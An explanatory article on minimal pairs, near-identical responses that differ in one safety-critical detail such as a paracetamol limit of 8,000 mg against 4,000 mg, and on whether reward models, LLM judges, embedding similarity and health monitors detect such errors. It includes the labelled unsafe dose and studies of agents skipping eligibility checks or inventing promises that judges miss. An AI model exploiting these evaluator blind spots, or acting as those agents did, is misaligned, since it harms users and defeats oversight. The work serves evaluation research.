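# Near-identical responses that differ in one safety-critical detail

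## What is a near-identical pair, and who has to tell its members apart?

Language models produce far more text than people can read, so developers use other models to grade much of it. These automated evaluators influence what a new model learns, which of several draft answers a user sees, and which errors show up in a company's safety statistics. Grading is hardest when two answers to the same question share almost every word and one of them contains a mistake that could hurt somebody. Researchers build such pairs to test whether an evaluator reacts to the mistake.

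Take the question of how much paracetamol (acetaminophen, in American usage) an adult can take in a day. One answer reads:

> An adult should take no more than 4,000 mg of paracetamol in any 24 hours. Leave at least 4 hours between doses. Do not take it together with other medicines that contain paracetamol, such as some cold and flu remedies.

Another reads:

The following response is unsafe because it gives twice the usual adult maximum of 4,000 mg in 24 hours: "An adult should take no more than 8,000 mg of paracetamol in any 24 hours. Leave at least 4 hours between doses. Do not take it together with other medicines that contain paracetamol, such as some cold and flu remedies."

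The 4,000 mg answer is correct. *Paracetamol for adults*, a page from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) last reviewed in March 2026, sets the limit at eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours and includes the four-hour gap and the warning about other medicines. NHS Fife (2025), a Scottish health board, states the limit as 4,000 mg. Both add that people who weigh less than about 50 kg may need less. The 8,000 mg in the wrong answer falls within the toxic range for an adult, which a case report from Nepal, *Successful management of delayed presentation of massive paracetamol overdose*, puts at 7.5 to 10 g. Someone who followed that answer would also spread the excess over the day. *Pattern of Paracetamol Poisoning*, a study of intensive-care patients, describes repeated excessive doses as riskier than a single overdose that doctors see early, because acute liver injury can develop even when the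 patient gets the antidote.

Each answer has 40 words, if a figure counts as a word, and 39 of them match position by position, an overlap of 97.5%. In a 400-word answer, the same error would leave 99.75% of the words matching, so the overlap increases with the length of the answer.

Other small edits do comparable damage. Changing "Do not take it" to "You can take it" keeps 38 of the 40 words, but a reader of the new answer would think it safe to add a cold remedy to a full dose. Deleting the sentence about the four-hour gap leaves 33 words, all from the correct answer and in the same order. Every remaining statement is true, but the reader never learns that taking the whole day's allowance at once is a bad idea. This is an error of omission, whereas the wrong number and the reversed warning are errors of commission, where something was added or changed. An evaluator that looks for false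 statements will find none in the shortened answer.

### What makes a pair minimal

The two responses in a minimal pair answer the same prompt in nearly the same text, but they differ in a detail that changes which of them is acceptable. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on such pairs as a common way to evaluate the evaluators, and its list of 13 clinical error types includes wrong doses and omitted safeguards. Contrast sets apply the same idea by surrounding one test item with small edits, most of which change its correct label.

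The condition about the verdict excludes many small edits. Replacing "4,000 mg" with "4 g" doesn't change the advice. Even a false number may not change the verdict. According to the NHS page, one extra dose is unlikely to cause problems, so an answer that gives a limit of 4,500 mg would be inaccurate but much less dangerous than one that gives 8,000 mg. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide where the verdict changes, because counting changed words can't determine that.

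Requiring the two texts to be nearly identical excludes many of the pairs that people use to test for safety. The safety portion of *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), for instance, pairs a refusal with a harmful answer to the same dangerous request. That comparison is worth making, but an evaluator could get every item right by recognising the opening words of a refusal, without knowing, for example, what dose of paracetamol is dangerous.

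There is no agreed percentage of overlap at which two responses count as nearly the same. The deletion above leaves 82.5% of the original words, noticeably less than the number swap does, but it still produces a near-identical pair because the remaining text is unchanged.

### The reward model: one number per answer

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y), its estimate of how good the response is. Developers train it on preference pairs, in which a person or another model has already picked the better response. For the scores they borrow the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the first response wins:

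P(preferred beats rejected) = σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training then minimises the loss

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected),

averaged over all the pairs. Suppose the model gives the 4,000 mg answer a reward of 2.0 and the 8,000 mg answer a reward of 1.0. The gap is 1.0, σ(1.0) is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss climbs to 1.31. If the model sees practically no difference and scores the answers 2.00 and 1.99, the probability is 0.5025, which is a coin toss, and the loss is 0.69.

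The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding ten to both leaves it unchanged, so a reward of 2.0 doesn't by itself mean that an answer is "safe" or "correct". The model has to learn about a dose by comparing answers, and if the answers in a pair also differ in length, tone and layout, it can learn from those differences too.

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy, the language model that writes the responses, directly on the preference pairs. In place of rewards, DPO uses the probabilities the policy gives the responses, measured against those of a reference model.

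### The embedding: closeness to another text

An embedding is a vector, often hundreds of numbers long, that a model computes to represent a text. To compare two texts, software usually takes the cosine of the angle between their vectors. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) calls this the de facto standard for text similarity. For vectors A and B,

cos θ = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖),

that is, the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. In two dimensions, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and lengths of 5 each, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling one of the vectors changes nothing, because only direction counts. The formula allows values from −1 to 1, though *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), a work on the automated grading of students' answers, notes that in practice embeddings of text fall between 0 and 1, with values near 1 read as "these mean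 much the same".

The cosine between two answers' embeddings measures how similar the answers are, not which one is right, so an embedding can only grade an answer against a trusted reference. If the 4,000 mg answer is the reference, an identical answer scores 1 and the 8,000 mg answer scores its cosine with the reference. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) found a cosine of 0.98 between two near-identical sentences after negating one of them. If the 8,000 mg answer also scored 0.98, the grader would have a difference of only 0.02 to separate it from the correct answer.

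### The judge: scoring alone or comparing

A judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to assess a response in words, with a score, or with a verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) distinguishes direct assessment from pairwise comparison. In direct assessment, the judge reads one response and gives it an absolute score. In pairwise comparison, it reads two responses to the same instruction and selects one.

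For a minimal pair, it matters a good deal whether the judge sees one answer or both. A judge that reads only the 8,000 mg answer sees a fluent, cautious paragraph with a sensible warning at the end, and has to check the number against what it knows without being prompted. If it also sees the 4,000 mg answer, the number is the only difference between the two. The judge still needs to know the right figure, but the comparison shows it which detail to check.

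Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared the two methods on 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses. OpenAI's GPT-5 first scored each response separately from 0 to 100, then saw both and either chose one or declared a tie.

| | Scored separately | Compared directly |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that ended in a tie | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Share of the possible gain over random choice | 21.1% | 61.2% |

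Much of the trouble with separate scores was that they were too coarse. On the study's main benchmark, GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, so many responses of different quality got the same score. When separate scoring produced a tie but one response was better according to the reference labels, direct comparison picked that response 78.5% of the time.

These figures probably don't carry over to the paracetamol example. Most of the responses came from different models or system prompts, so they differed throughout, and 500 of the pairs set a normal response against a deliberately unhelpful one, which inflates the overall figures. Accuracy also fell to 66.3% where the gap in quality was small. A minimal pair doesn't fit that pattern neatly, because its responses differ only slightly in text but greatly in quality.

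According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), however, comparison increases the pull of superficial traits such as wordiness and tone. It also makes judges sensitive to the order of the two responses, so careful users run both orders and combine the results. The responses in a minimal pair hardly differ in wordiness or tone, so order is the more likely source of error. A larger limitation is that, outside a laboratory, the wrong answer usually appears without the correct one to compare it with.

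### What a missed detail costs

In training, the policy learns from the evaluator's score. In *RSIMed*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a medical model to diagnose rare diseases. Their reward combines several evaluators: a judge's verdicts and grades make up 55% of it, exact agreement with the reference diagnosis 20%, correct formatting 20%, and embedding similarity to the reference 5%. The policy writes eight responses to each question. The training method computes an advantage for each response by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation (plus a tiny constant). The advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response.

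A group might contain eight paracetamol answers that are identical except for the dose, which is correct in four and 8,000 mg in the other four. If all eight score 0.80, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about the dose. If the correct answers score 0.81, dividing by the standard deviation turns that small difference into advantages of roughly +1 and −1, which push the policy strongly toward the correct dose. The push toward 8,000 mg would be just as strong if those answers had the extra 0.01. Real groups also vary in style and reasoning. If that variation gives the scores a standard deviation of 0.10, the same 0.01 shifts the advantage by only about 0.1, and the dose has little effect compared with everything else the evaluator rewards.

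Such ties become more common as a model improves. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), another medical training project, the rate of exact ties rose from 2.80% in the first pass through the training data to 7.73% in the third, when 85.2% of the ties were at the maximum reward. A judge that compared the tied responses in both directions restored a learning signal in only 90 of 847 tied groups, far fewer than the GPT-5 comparisons would suggest. Some of those responses may have been equally good, but a response with a wrong dose also receives a full score when the evaluator does not look for the error.

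Developers also use evaluators to choose among answers. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers to one prompt and the system delivers the one with the highest score. If three answers give 4,000 mg, one gives 8,000 mg and all four tie, the system picks at random and the user has a one-in-four chance of getting the dangerous answer. Landesberg found that in sets of four answers, two or more shared the top score in 99% of cases.

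Rejection sampling can put the error into the next model's training data. As a textbook chapter from Manning describes it, a reward model ranks newly written responses and developers fine-tune the original model on the best of them, which would include an answer with a wrong dose if it got a high reward. Filters that remove duplicates can instead discard one member of a minimal pair before training. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a project on checking factual claims, keeps the first claim it encounters and drops later ones whose cosine similarity to it is 0.70 or higher. Such a rule would keep whichever paracetamol answer came first in the file. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset for image generators, avoided filtering by word overlap because prompts with shared phrasing can differ in critical details. It used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8 instead, which could still remove one of two such prompts.

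Monitoring comes last, after someone has received the answer. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes automated monitors that track possible factual errors in health conversations, and reports that the share of responses with at least one flagged issue fell by 71% in two months. That figure includes only errors the monitor flags, so it doesn't reflect a swapped number that the monitor misses. The monitor also has only one answer to check, without the other member of the pair for comparison. By July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about their health.

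## How are such pairs built, and how is success on them scored?

An evaluator can do well on an ordinary test without reacting to details such as a dose. Researchers usually split one large set of examples at random, then train a model on one part and test it on the other. Any accidental pattern in how people wrote the examples therefore appears in both parts. In SNLI, for example, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in the examples where it does. A model can raise its score by answering "doesn't follow" whenever it sees the word "cat", without learning anything about logic.

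In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked dataset builders to make contrast sets by editing their own test items by hand. The cat rule fails on such a set because the right answer changes while the cat stays in the text.

### What a contrast set tests

The idea has a geometric form. Treat every possible input as a point with a correct label. The decision boundary is the way the whole space divides into labels, and the local decision boundary around an item x is the part of that division close to x:

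{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}.

Here x′ is a neighbouring input, y′ is its correct label, d is a measure of distance and ε is a small number. If x is the correct paracetamol answer, its neighbours include the versions with 8,000 mg, 4 g or the warning reversed, each with its own label. A contrast set is a sample of these neighbours. In practice, d has no formula, and experts decide what counts as a small change.

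For DROP, a dataset of questions that require reasoning over the numbers in a paragraph, the experts added a reasoning step, swapped "shortest" for "longest", or changed the order of two events. For NLVR2, where a model decides whether a sentence is true of two photographs, they changed "two dogs" to "three dogs" or replaced a photograph. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a thousand would take 17 to 50 hours. The experts did not look at any model's answers, so that the edits would not target one model's quirks. They also kept the edits out of the training data (adding them would be counterfactual augmentation).

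Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which a model gets everything right, the original item included. Gardner and colleagues tested models that were at or near the best of their day on ten datasets. These are five of them:

| Dataset | Original test items | Edited items | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (is a film review positive?) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM (does an argument support a claim?) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
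| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

The first two columns of figures give percentage accuracy, except for DROP, which uses a score with partial credit. Consistency isn't comparable across rows because the model must get every edit in a set right, and an IMDb set has one edit while a BoolQ set has nearly five.

To check whether the edited items were simply harder, the researchers took the test themselves on four datasets, each answering only items written by others. Their accuracy on IMDb barely changed, from 94.3% on the original items to 93.9% on the edited ones. On Quoref, a reading test, their accuracy fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so difficulty explains only part of the model's 15.1-point drop on that dataset.

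Today's models are far stronger than these, so the table doesn't predict their scores, but it does show how much an ordinary test can miss. Failing a contrast set proves that a model has the boundary in the wrong place, but passing doesn't prove that the boundary is right, because nobody can write out every neighbour of an item.

### Making the wrong answer

Expert editing is slow and covers only the mistakes the experts thought of. A faster method is to tell a language model to write the wrong answer. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) did this for some of the factual questions in *RewardBench 2*, a test for reward models, by instructing models to make subtle errors. Two other language models then judged each answer independently, and the researchers kept it only if both agreed on whether it was accurate.

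The instruction can fail unnoticed if nobody reads the answers it produces. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) had models write true and false answers about Turkish texts and asked judges to pick the true one. One judge was right 64% of the time, against 96% on an English benchmark. The gap remained when the test grew from 50 to 500 items, and Ballı could explain it by the judge's training languages. Then Ballı read the false answers. A wrong setting had cut them off after five tokens (word fragments), so 81% were the start of a phrase such as "Of course" and 12% copied the true answer. Once Ballı corrected the setting, the judge got every item right.

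Errors that a model writes properly can still be unrepresentative of real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), two clear-cut kinds of logical mistake made up 68% of the model's errors, while 28% of real students' submissions fitted none of the named categories. Difficulty also depends on which model writes the errors. *FLAWS* (2025), which inserts errors into scientific papers, found GPT-5's errors generally harder to identify than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A false answer may also be recognizable from its length, negations or hedging, which *Judging by the Cover* (2026) measures in order to clean up truthfulness tests. These problems can make a test too easy. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), automated reviewers did worse on real mistakes in papers than on contradictions that a model had inserted.

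Researchers can avoid artificial errors by asking models an ordinary question many times and keeping the wrong answers, as Malik and colleagues did for mathematics. Someone still has to identify the wrong answers, which Malik's team did by using majority voting to find candidates and then checking every item by hand. Two answers sampled this way also tend to differ throughout, so the method can't isolate the detail that matters.

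The remaining method injects a single fault into a verified text. It comes from mutation testing, which software engineers have used for about half a century. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small artificial fault, and engineers run their tests on them. The mutation score is the percentage of mutants that the tests can distinguish from the original. Two standard rules for making mutants, called mutation operators, are replacing a constant and deleting a statement. In the paracetamol answer, these would produce the wrong dose and the missing four-hour gap. When researchers apply the method to text, the evaluator takes the place of the software tests.

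Researchers have long asked whether mutants resemble real faults. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For 73% of the faults, a test that exposed the real fault also caught additional mutants. For 63 faults, the team could think of no operator that would have produced a suitable mutant. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test should catch them. For example, replacing "4,000 mg" with "4 g" leaves the dose unchanged.

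The quality of an injected fault depends on the text around it. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built pairs of clinical notes, one complete and one with a fact missing. They checked 98 reference notes from public collections against transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, so they corrected the notes before removing facts. Even then, 55 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed inspection, mostly because the note still stated the fact somewhere else or no longer read naturally. Discarding those attempts kept the labels reliable, but the resulting set underrepresents notes that repeat themselves, as real ones often do.

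An advantage of injecting errors by a fixed rule is that a program can check the edits. Ballı wrote a script to change the first number in each of 50 sentences, but made it skip some at random. A simple comparison of the original and edited texts found all 20 skipped sentences. This check confirms that the text changed, but not that the change is dangerous or sounds natural. Some studies also include harmless edits as a control, to see whether an evaluator reacts to the editing itself.

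### Scoring ten invented pairs

Suppose an evaluator scores answers from 0 to 10 and flags anything below 6 as faulty. It reads ten minimal pairs, one answer at a time:

| Pairs | Fault | Correct answer | Flawed twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | wrong dose | 9, passes | 3, flagged |
| 3 | missing gap between doses | 8, passes | 7, passes |
| 1 | reversed warning | 5, flagged | 5, flagged |
| 1 | wrong unit | 5, flagged | 7, passes |

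The same twenty verdicts produce six quite different figures:

| Score | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher | 8/10 = 80% |
| Contrast consistency | share of pairs with both verdicts right | 5/10 = 50% |
| Recall | share of flawed answers that the evaluator flags | 6/10 = 60% |
| False-alarm rate | share of correct answers that the evaluator flags | 2/10 = 20% |
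| Paired discrimination, by flags | recall minus false-alarm rate | 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40 |
| Paired discrimination, by ranking | share of pairs in which the flawed answer scores lower, with ties counting half | 8.5/10 = 0.85 |

Paired discrimination can be scored by flags or by ranking, and the two scores have different chance levels. With flags, 0 means that the evaluator flags flawed texts no more often than their correct twins, and 1 is perfect. With ranking, an evaluator that guesses gets 0.5, which would be a respectable score with flags.

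Discrimination by flags can also be computed by counting the pairs in which exactly one answer gets a flag, because pairs in which both or neither get one cancel out. Here the evaluator flags only the flawed answer in five of the ten pairs and only the correct answer in one, so discrimination is again (5 − 1)/10 = 0.40. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) applies this formula to medical records.

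Discrimination by flags depends heavily on where the flag line is set. If the evaluator flagged anything below 8, it would catch all ten flawed answers with the same two false alarms, and discrimination by flags would double to +0.80. Discrimination by ranking would stay at 0.85, because no score has changed. The three answers without the four-hour gap show why both measures are useful. The evaluator ranked them one point below their twins, but with the line at 6 a patient would still have received them.

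Fox and colleagues measure how well a judge ranks correct notes above flawed ones. They treat this score as an upper limit on the judge's performance, because in real use it has no correct version to compare an answer with, so they also report recall and the false-alarm rate for single notes. One judge scored 0.939 on the ranking measure for notes with added or altered content, but 0.827 for clinical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors. The injected errors may have been easier to detect, but the judge also had no transcript to check the physician-labelled texts against.

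The scoring of ties, where both responses get the same verdict, can change a result just as much. A model in *Euston* (2026), a project on checking mathematical statements, gave different verdicts in only 41% of pairs and was right in 84.1% of those. Its score over all pairs was 64.0% with half credit for ties, and would be about 34% with no credit. The number of candidates also matters. Most of *RewardBench 2* sets one correct answer against three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% rather than the 50% expected with pairs.

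The name a study gives its score may not show which kind of score it is. *RPCBench* (2026), a test of whether models challenge false premises, reports a "paired premise discrimination" of 49.05%, the share of pairs in which a model criticised the flawed request and accepted the clean one. Under the definitions above, this is contrast consistency.

### High recall with no discrimination

Recall can be badly wrong, even though it is the most natural figure to report after injecting faults. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a customer-support desk where a scripted agent handles refund requests flawlessly, using tools to look up orders, check eligibility and pay money. Mohammadi made 300 faulty runs of six kinds, each by making one edit to a correct run and replaying it, to compare with 100 clean runs.

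Four kinds of fault left the final reply to the customer exactly the same. For instance, the agent might pay a refund without checking eligibility and send the same message as before. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, saw only the customer's request and the reply, so it could not detect these faults. Its recall was still 34% on two of the four kinds, 74% on another and 76% on the last. Its paired discrimination by flags was zero on all four, because it flagged the clean twins just as often.

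The judge had high recall on two kinds of fault because they could occur only where a refund was due, and it often flagged replies in those cases even when they were clean. It flagged 23 of 34 clean replies that granted a refund, but none of 50 clean replies in three kinds of case where the agent had to refuse. When Mohammadi reran the prompt two months later on newer software, recall on the four kinds of fault fell to between 20% and 26%, and discrimination was still zero.

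That zero follows from the design, since a judge can't detect a difference it never receives. When the same model received every step and was instructed to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs, a discrimination of +1.00. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, also received every step and reached 99% recall by flagging 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one.

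One kind of fault is more like the paracetamol pairs because it added a single invented promise to the reply, such as a voucher or a courier collection. This time, the inputs to both 14-billion-parameter judges included the difference. The judge given only the request and reply had 50% recall but a discrimination of just +0.16, and the judge that checked every step scored +0.18. The step-checking judge caught the voucher promise in 8 of 8 cases, but caught the other three promises in only 1 of 42.

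Mohammadi also ran the 14-billion-parameter model as the agent 60 times to see which faults arise without injection. A rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13, whereas it had caught 44 of 50 injected early stops. Thirteen runs are a small sample, but in the seven the judge missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that read as if the problem had been resolved, a kind of early stop that the injector never produced.

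## Does embedding similarity register the detail that matters?

Grading by embedding similarity penalizes a wrong dose only to the extent that the error lowers the response's cosine similarity to the reference answer. In most tests, such an error changes the embedding very little, often less than a harmless rewording does.

### What the training rewards

An embedding model learns from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Training moves the vectors of each pair closer together and away from the vectors of other texts. Similarity therefore depends on the task the pairs represent, which is why *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) argues against the idea of a single best model.

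For a text A with partner P, a common loss function is

−log [ exp(s(A, P)/τ) / Σ exp(s(A, D)/τ) ],

where s is cosine similarity, τ is a small constant such as 0.05, and the sum runs over P and every other candidate text D in the same training batch. Suppose A is the question about paracetamol, P is the correct answer with a cosine of 0.80, and the batch also holds fifteen texts about football, tax and cookery with cosines of 0.20. The loss is about 0.0001, so training has almost nothing left to correct. Recognising the topic was enough to get there, and the dose played no part.

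If the batch also contained the 8,000 mg answer, with the same cosine of 0.80, the loss would rise to 0.69 and training would push the model to use the number of milligrams. Developers call such a text a hard negative. Batches drawn at random from the web almost never contain one this close.

### One word in fifty

A simple model shows how little one word can change an embedding. In this model, an answer has fifty different words, each with a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, and the answer's embedding is the average of those vectors. Replacing one word with an unrelated one leaves 49 of the 50 vectors unchanged, so the cosine between the old and new answers is 49/50, or 0.98. Even if the new word's vector points in exactly the opposite direction to the old one's, the cosine is 48/50, or 0.96.

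Dangerous replacements are usually closer than that. "4,000" and "8,000" appear in similar sentences, so their vectors might have a cosine of 0.8, which would make the cosine between the answers 49.8/50, or 0.996. A faithful paraphrase that replaces twenty words with synonyms, each with a cosine of 0.7 to the original, scores (30 + 14)/50, or 0.88. The answer with the wrong dose therefore scores higher than the correct paraphrase. Averaging also discards word order, so swapping "before" and "after" between two instructions would not change the score.

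In current models, each word's vector depends on the words around it, and some models use only the vector at the last position, so in principle one "not" could change the whole sentence's vector. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, argue that embeddings can still miss such differences. If a sentence's vector has to stay close to the vector of each thing the sentence mentions, the best position for it is roughly their sum, and a sum doesn't record which word modifies which. They conclude that some pairs differing only in negation, order or attachment must sit as close together as paraphrases do. The argument adapts a proof about image–text models and shows only that such pairs exist, so experiments are needed to find out how common they are.

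### Numbers

In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested whether embeddings register differences in numbers. Their dataset, EmbedNum-1K, has 1,000 finance questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gives Alice a 20% stake and the other gives her 5%. A model passes an item if the correct answer's embedding has the higher cosine similarity to the question's. They tested 13 embedding models on the original set and on 17 versions with the numbers in other formats. Average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

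| Format | Example | Average of 13 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit after "0." | 0.8 | 61.6% | 74.2% |
| Percentage | 8% | 59.7% | 69.9% |
| Single digit | 8 | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| Two decimal places | 8.67 | 51.1% | 53.8% |
| Four digits with a comma | 3,035 | 50.5% | 53.3% |
| Four digits | 3035 | 50.0% | 52.3% |

Models built on large language models averaged 56% accuracy, and older, smaller encoders averaged 51%. Extra training on financial text brought no clear improvement. Accuracy was lower for numbers with more significant figures, partly because software splits long numbers into fragments before the model processes them. A daily limit of 4,000 mg is in one of the formats where every model's accuracy was close to chance.

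EmbedNum-1K differs somewhat from the task of grading medical answers, though. Each item compares a question with two answers, and the model must represent that 20 is more than 15 to choose correctly. A grader with a reference answer only needs the vectors for 4,000 mg and 8,000 mg to differ, and a model could meet that requirement and still fail the test. The items are also synthetic and financial, and the only commercial models tested were Fin-E5 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

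In a second experiment, which bears more directly on this question, Deng and colleagues wrote one sentence about a shareholding, filled in every number from 1 to 1,000, and compared each version with the next. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the cosine similarities clustered just below 1, whereas bare numbers without the sentence were further apart. Versions with 400 and 401 ought to be close, so that result alone isn't strong evidence that the embedding misses the number. But accuracy generally rose when the researchers removed the financial context from their questions and answers, which suggests that the surrounding words do obscure the number.

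### Negation, and the trouble with comparing it to paraphrase

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and added a negated copy of the first sentence in each pair. For "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", the widely used model bge-base gave a cosine similarity of 0.88 with a paraphrase and 0.96 with the negation. Across eight recent models, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation in 77% of the test pairs with the highest human ratings. In pairs that people had rated only roughly equivalent, the negation scored higher about half the time.

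Larger language models have the same weakness. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) swapped single words for antonyms or inserted negations, and no model's embeddings changed as much as the difference in meaning would suggest.

*Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (Blagec, Xu and colleagues, 2021; first published in a journal in 2019) compared 13 negated sentence pairs and 7 antonym pairs with 11 pairs that experts had rated highly similar. All six models gave the contradictory pairs a higher average cosine similarity than the similar pairs. For example, sent2vec averaged 0.967 for negated pairs, 0.983 for antonym pairs and 0.706 for similar pairs. The researchers ran no significance test because they had so few sentences, and the models are long out of date.

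All these comparisons mix differences in meaning with differences in wording. People reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they replace most of the words when they restate it faithfully. In the texts from *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), a reversal and its original shared about 72% of their combined vocabulary, while a full restatement and its original shared about 6%. Any measure that tracks wording will therefore tend to rate reversals as more similar to the original than faithful restatements, regardless of how well it captures meaning.

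Frias built a set in which wording and meaning vary independently. Each instruction has paraphrases that keep its decision and reversals that flip it, both in close and distant wording. With word overlap held equal, reversals changed the embedding more than paraphrases did in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two strongest models separated reversals from paraphrases with ranking scores between 0.79 and 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. The model that one company had deployed scored near chance. The set is small, with ten pairs for each combination and labels from one annotator, but enough to refute the claim that embeddings can't represent negation at all.

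This only partly helps a grader, because a correct answer from a user's chatbot will seldom repeat the wording of the reference. The comparison that matters in practice is therefore the unequal one, between a reworded correct answer and a near-copy with an error. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026), the largest test of this comparison, used a language model to write two versions of each of about 83,000 texts. One version changed the style but kept the facts, and the other was nearly identical to the original but changed a single fact. On 8,327 held-out items, a small embedding model with 80 million parameters gave the false copies an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original, compared with 0.83 for the faithful rewrites. It placed the false copy closer to the original 99.58% of the time.

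The rewrites averaged 574 words, compared with 116 for the originals, which makes the test harsher than most grading. Length doesn't fully explain the false copies' lead, which still averaged 0.12 in the quarter of items with the shortest rewrites. Even those rewrites were up to three and a half times as long as the originals.

### Medical text

Training on medical vocabulary doesn't reliably help. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports a cosine similarity between "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" of 0.80 and 0.87 for two general models and 0.96 for a medical one. The project still chose the medical model because it handled medical terms best overall.

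One wrong word in a radiology report can place a tumour in the wrong lung. *QureRadEmbed* (Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the stock Qwen3-Embedding-4B could identify which of two descriptions matched a third. The model was right 52.1% of the time when the two descriptions differed in size and 66.1% when they differed in side. The team, from the radiology company Qure.ai, then trained the model on millions of examples, including many that varied one attribute at a time. Its average accuracy rose to 99.6% on short synthetic descriptions covering ten attributes.

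The gain nearly vanished in full reports. The researchers swapped left and right in one sentence of a report, then tested whether the specially trained model scored the altered report as less similar to the original than a faithful paraphrase of the whole report. It did so in only 9.7% of chest X-ray comparisons and 7.4% of CT comparisons, while guessing would have scored 50%. Matching the reports sentence by sentence raised the figures to 45.2% and 63.0%. GREEN, a language model that reads both reports and lists the errors, reached 80.6% and 77.8%.

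Researchers have long graded machine-written reports by their similarity to a reference text. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases. BERTScore compares the texts token by token, using the cosine between contextual embeddings (*RadEval*, 2025). According to *RadMatch* (2026), all three give lower scores to paraphrases and miss factual errors.

*RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the word-counting scores on five versions of each of 2,448 reports, ranging from a harmless rewording to one in which every finding was reversed. BLEU-1 ranked all five correctly for only 7.7% of reports, and ROUGE-L for 2.5%. One reason is that the fifth version can share more words with the reference than the fourth, even though it is worse. The fourth turns every abnormal finding into a normal one, while the fifth reverses the statements, which brings the abnormal words back.

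RadSEM splits both reports into single statements and forbids matches between statements that can't both be true. It ranked all five versions correctly for 81.9% of reports, and in a separate test it scored the synonymous rewrite higher than the contradictory one in 597 of 599 cases. The matching step relies on GPT-5, a language model, working under strict rules, and the team that designed the score also created the five-version test.

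Cosine similarity does better at ranking ordinary machine-written reports, which may contain several errors. Prabhu and colleagues measured how well different metrics agreed with error counts from six radiologists, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. MedEmbed-base, a medical embedding model, scored 0.392, not far below GREEN's 0.445, while BERTScore scored 0.227. A cosine score can therefore be somewhat useful for judging overall quality and still miss a single swap of left and right.

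### Gates, caches and rewards

Software often turns the cosine into a yes-or-no decision by setting a threshold. One system that Frias audited was meant to detect when an AI agent's rewritten instructions had drifted from their original meaning, and raised an alarm if the cosine fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 changes of meaning. The change from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96, and no altered instruction scored below 0.83. Going by the scores alone, weakening "must" to "should" and altering a quantity or unit were among the worst-handled kinds of change.

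An answer grader in LlamaIndex, a popular toolkit, accepts an answer if its embedding's cosine similarity to the reference answer's is at least 0.8. In Frias's tests, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model, and its recall exceeded its false-alarm rate by at most 0.175. Moving the threshold wouldn't have fixed this, because the best cut-off shifted by between 0.11 and 0.56 depending on how much wording the texts shared, which the grader doesn't measure.

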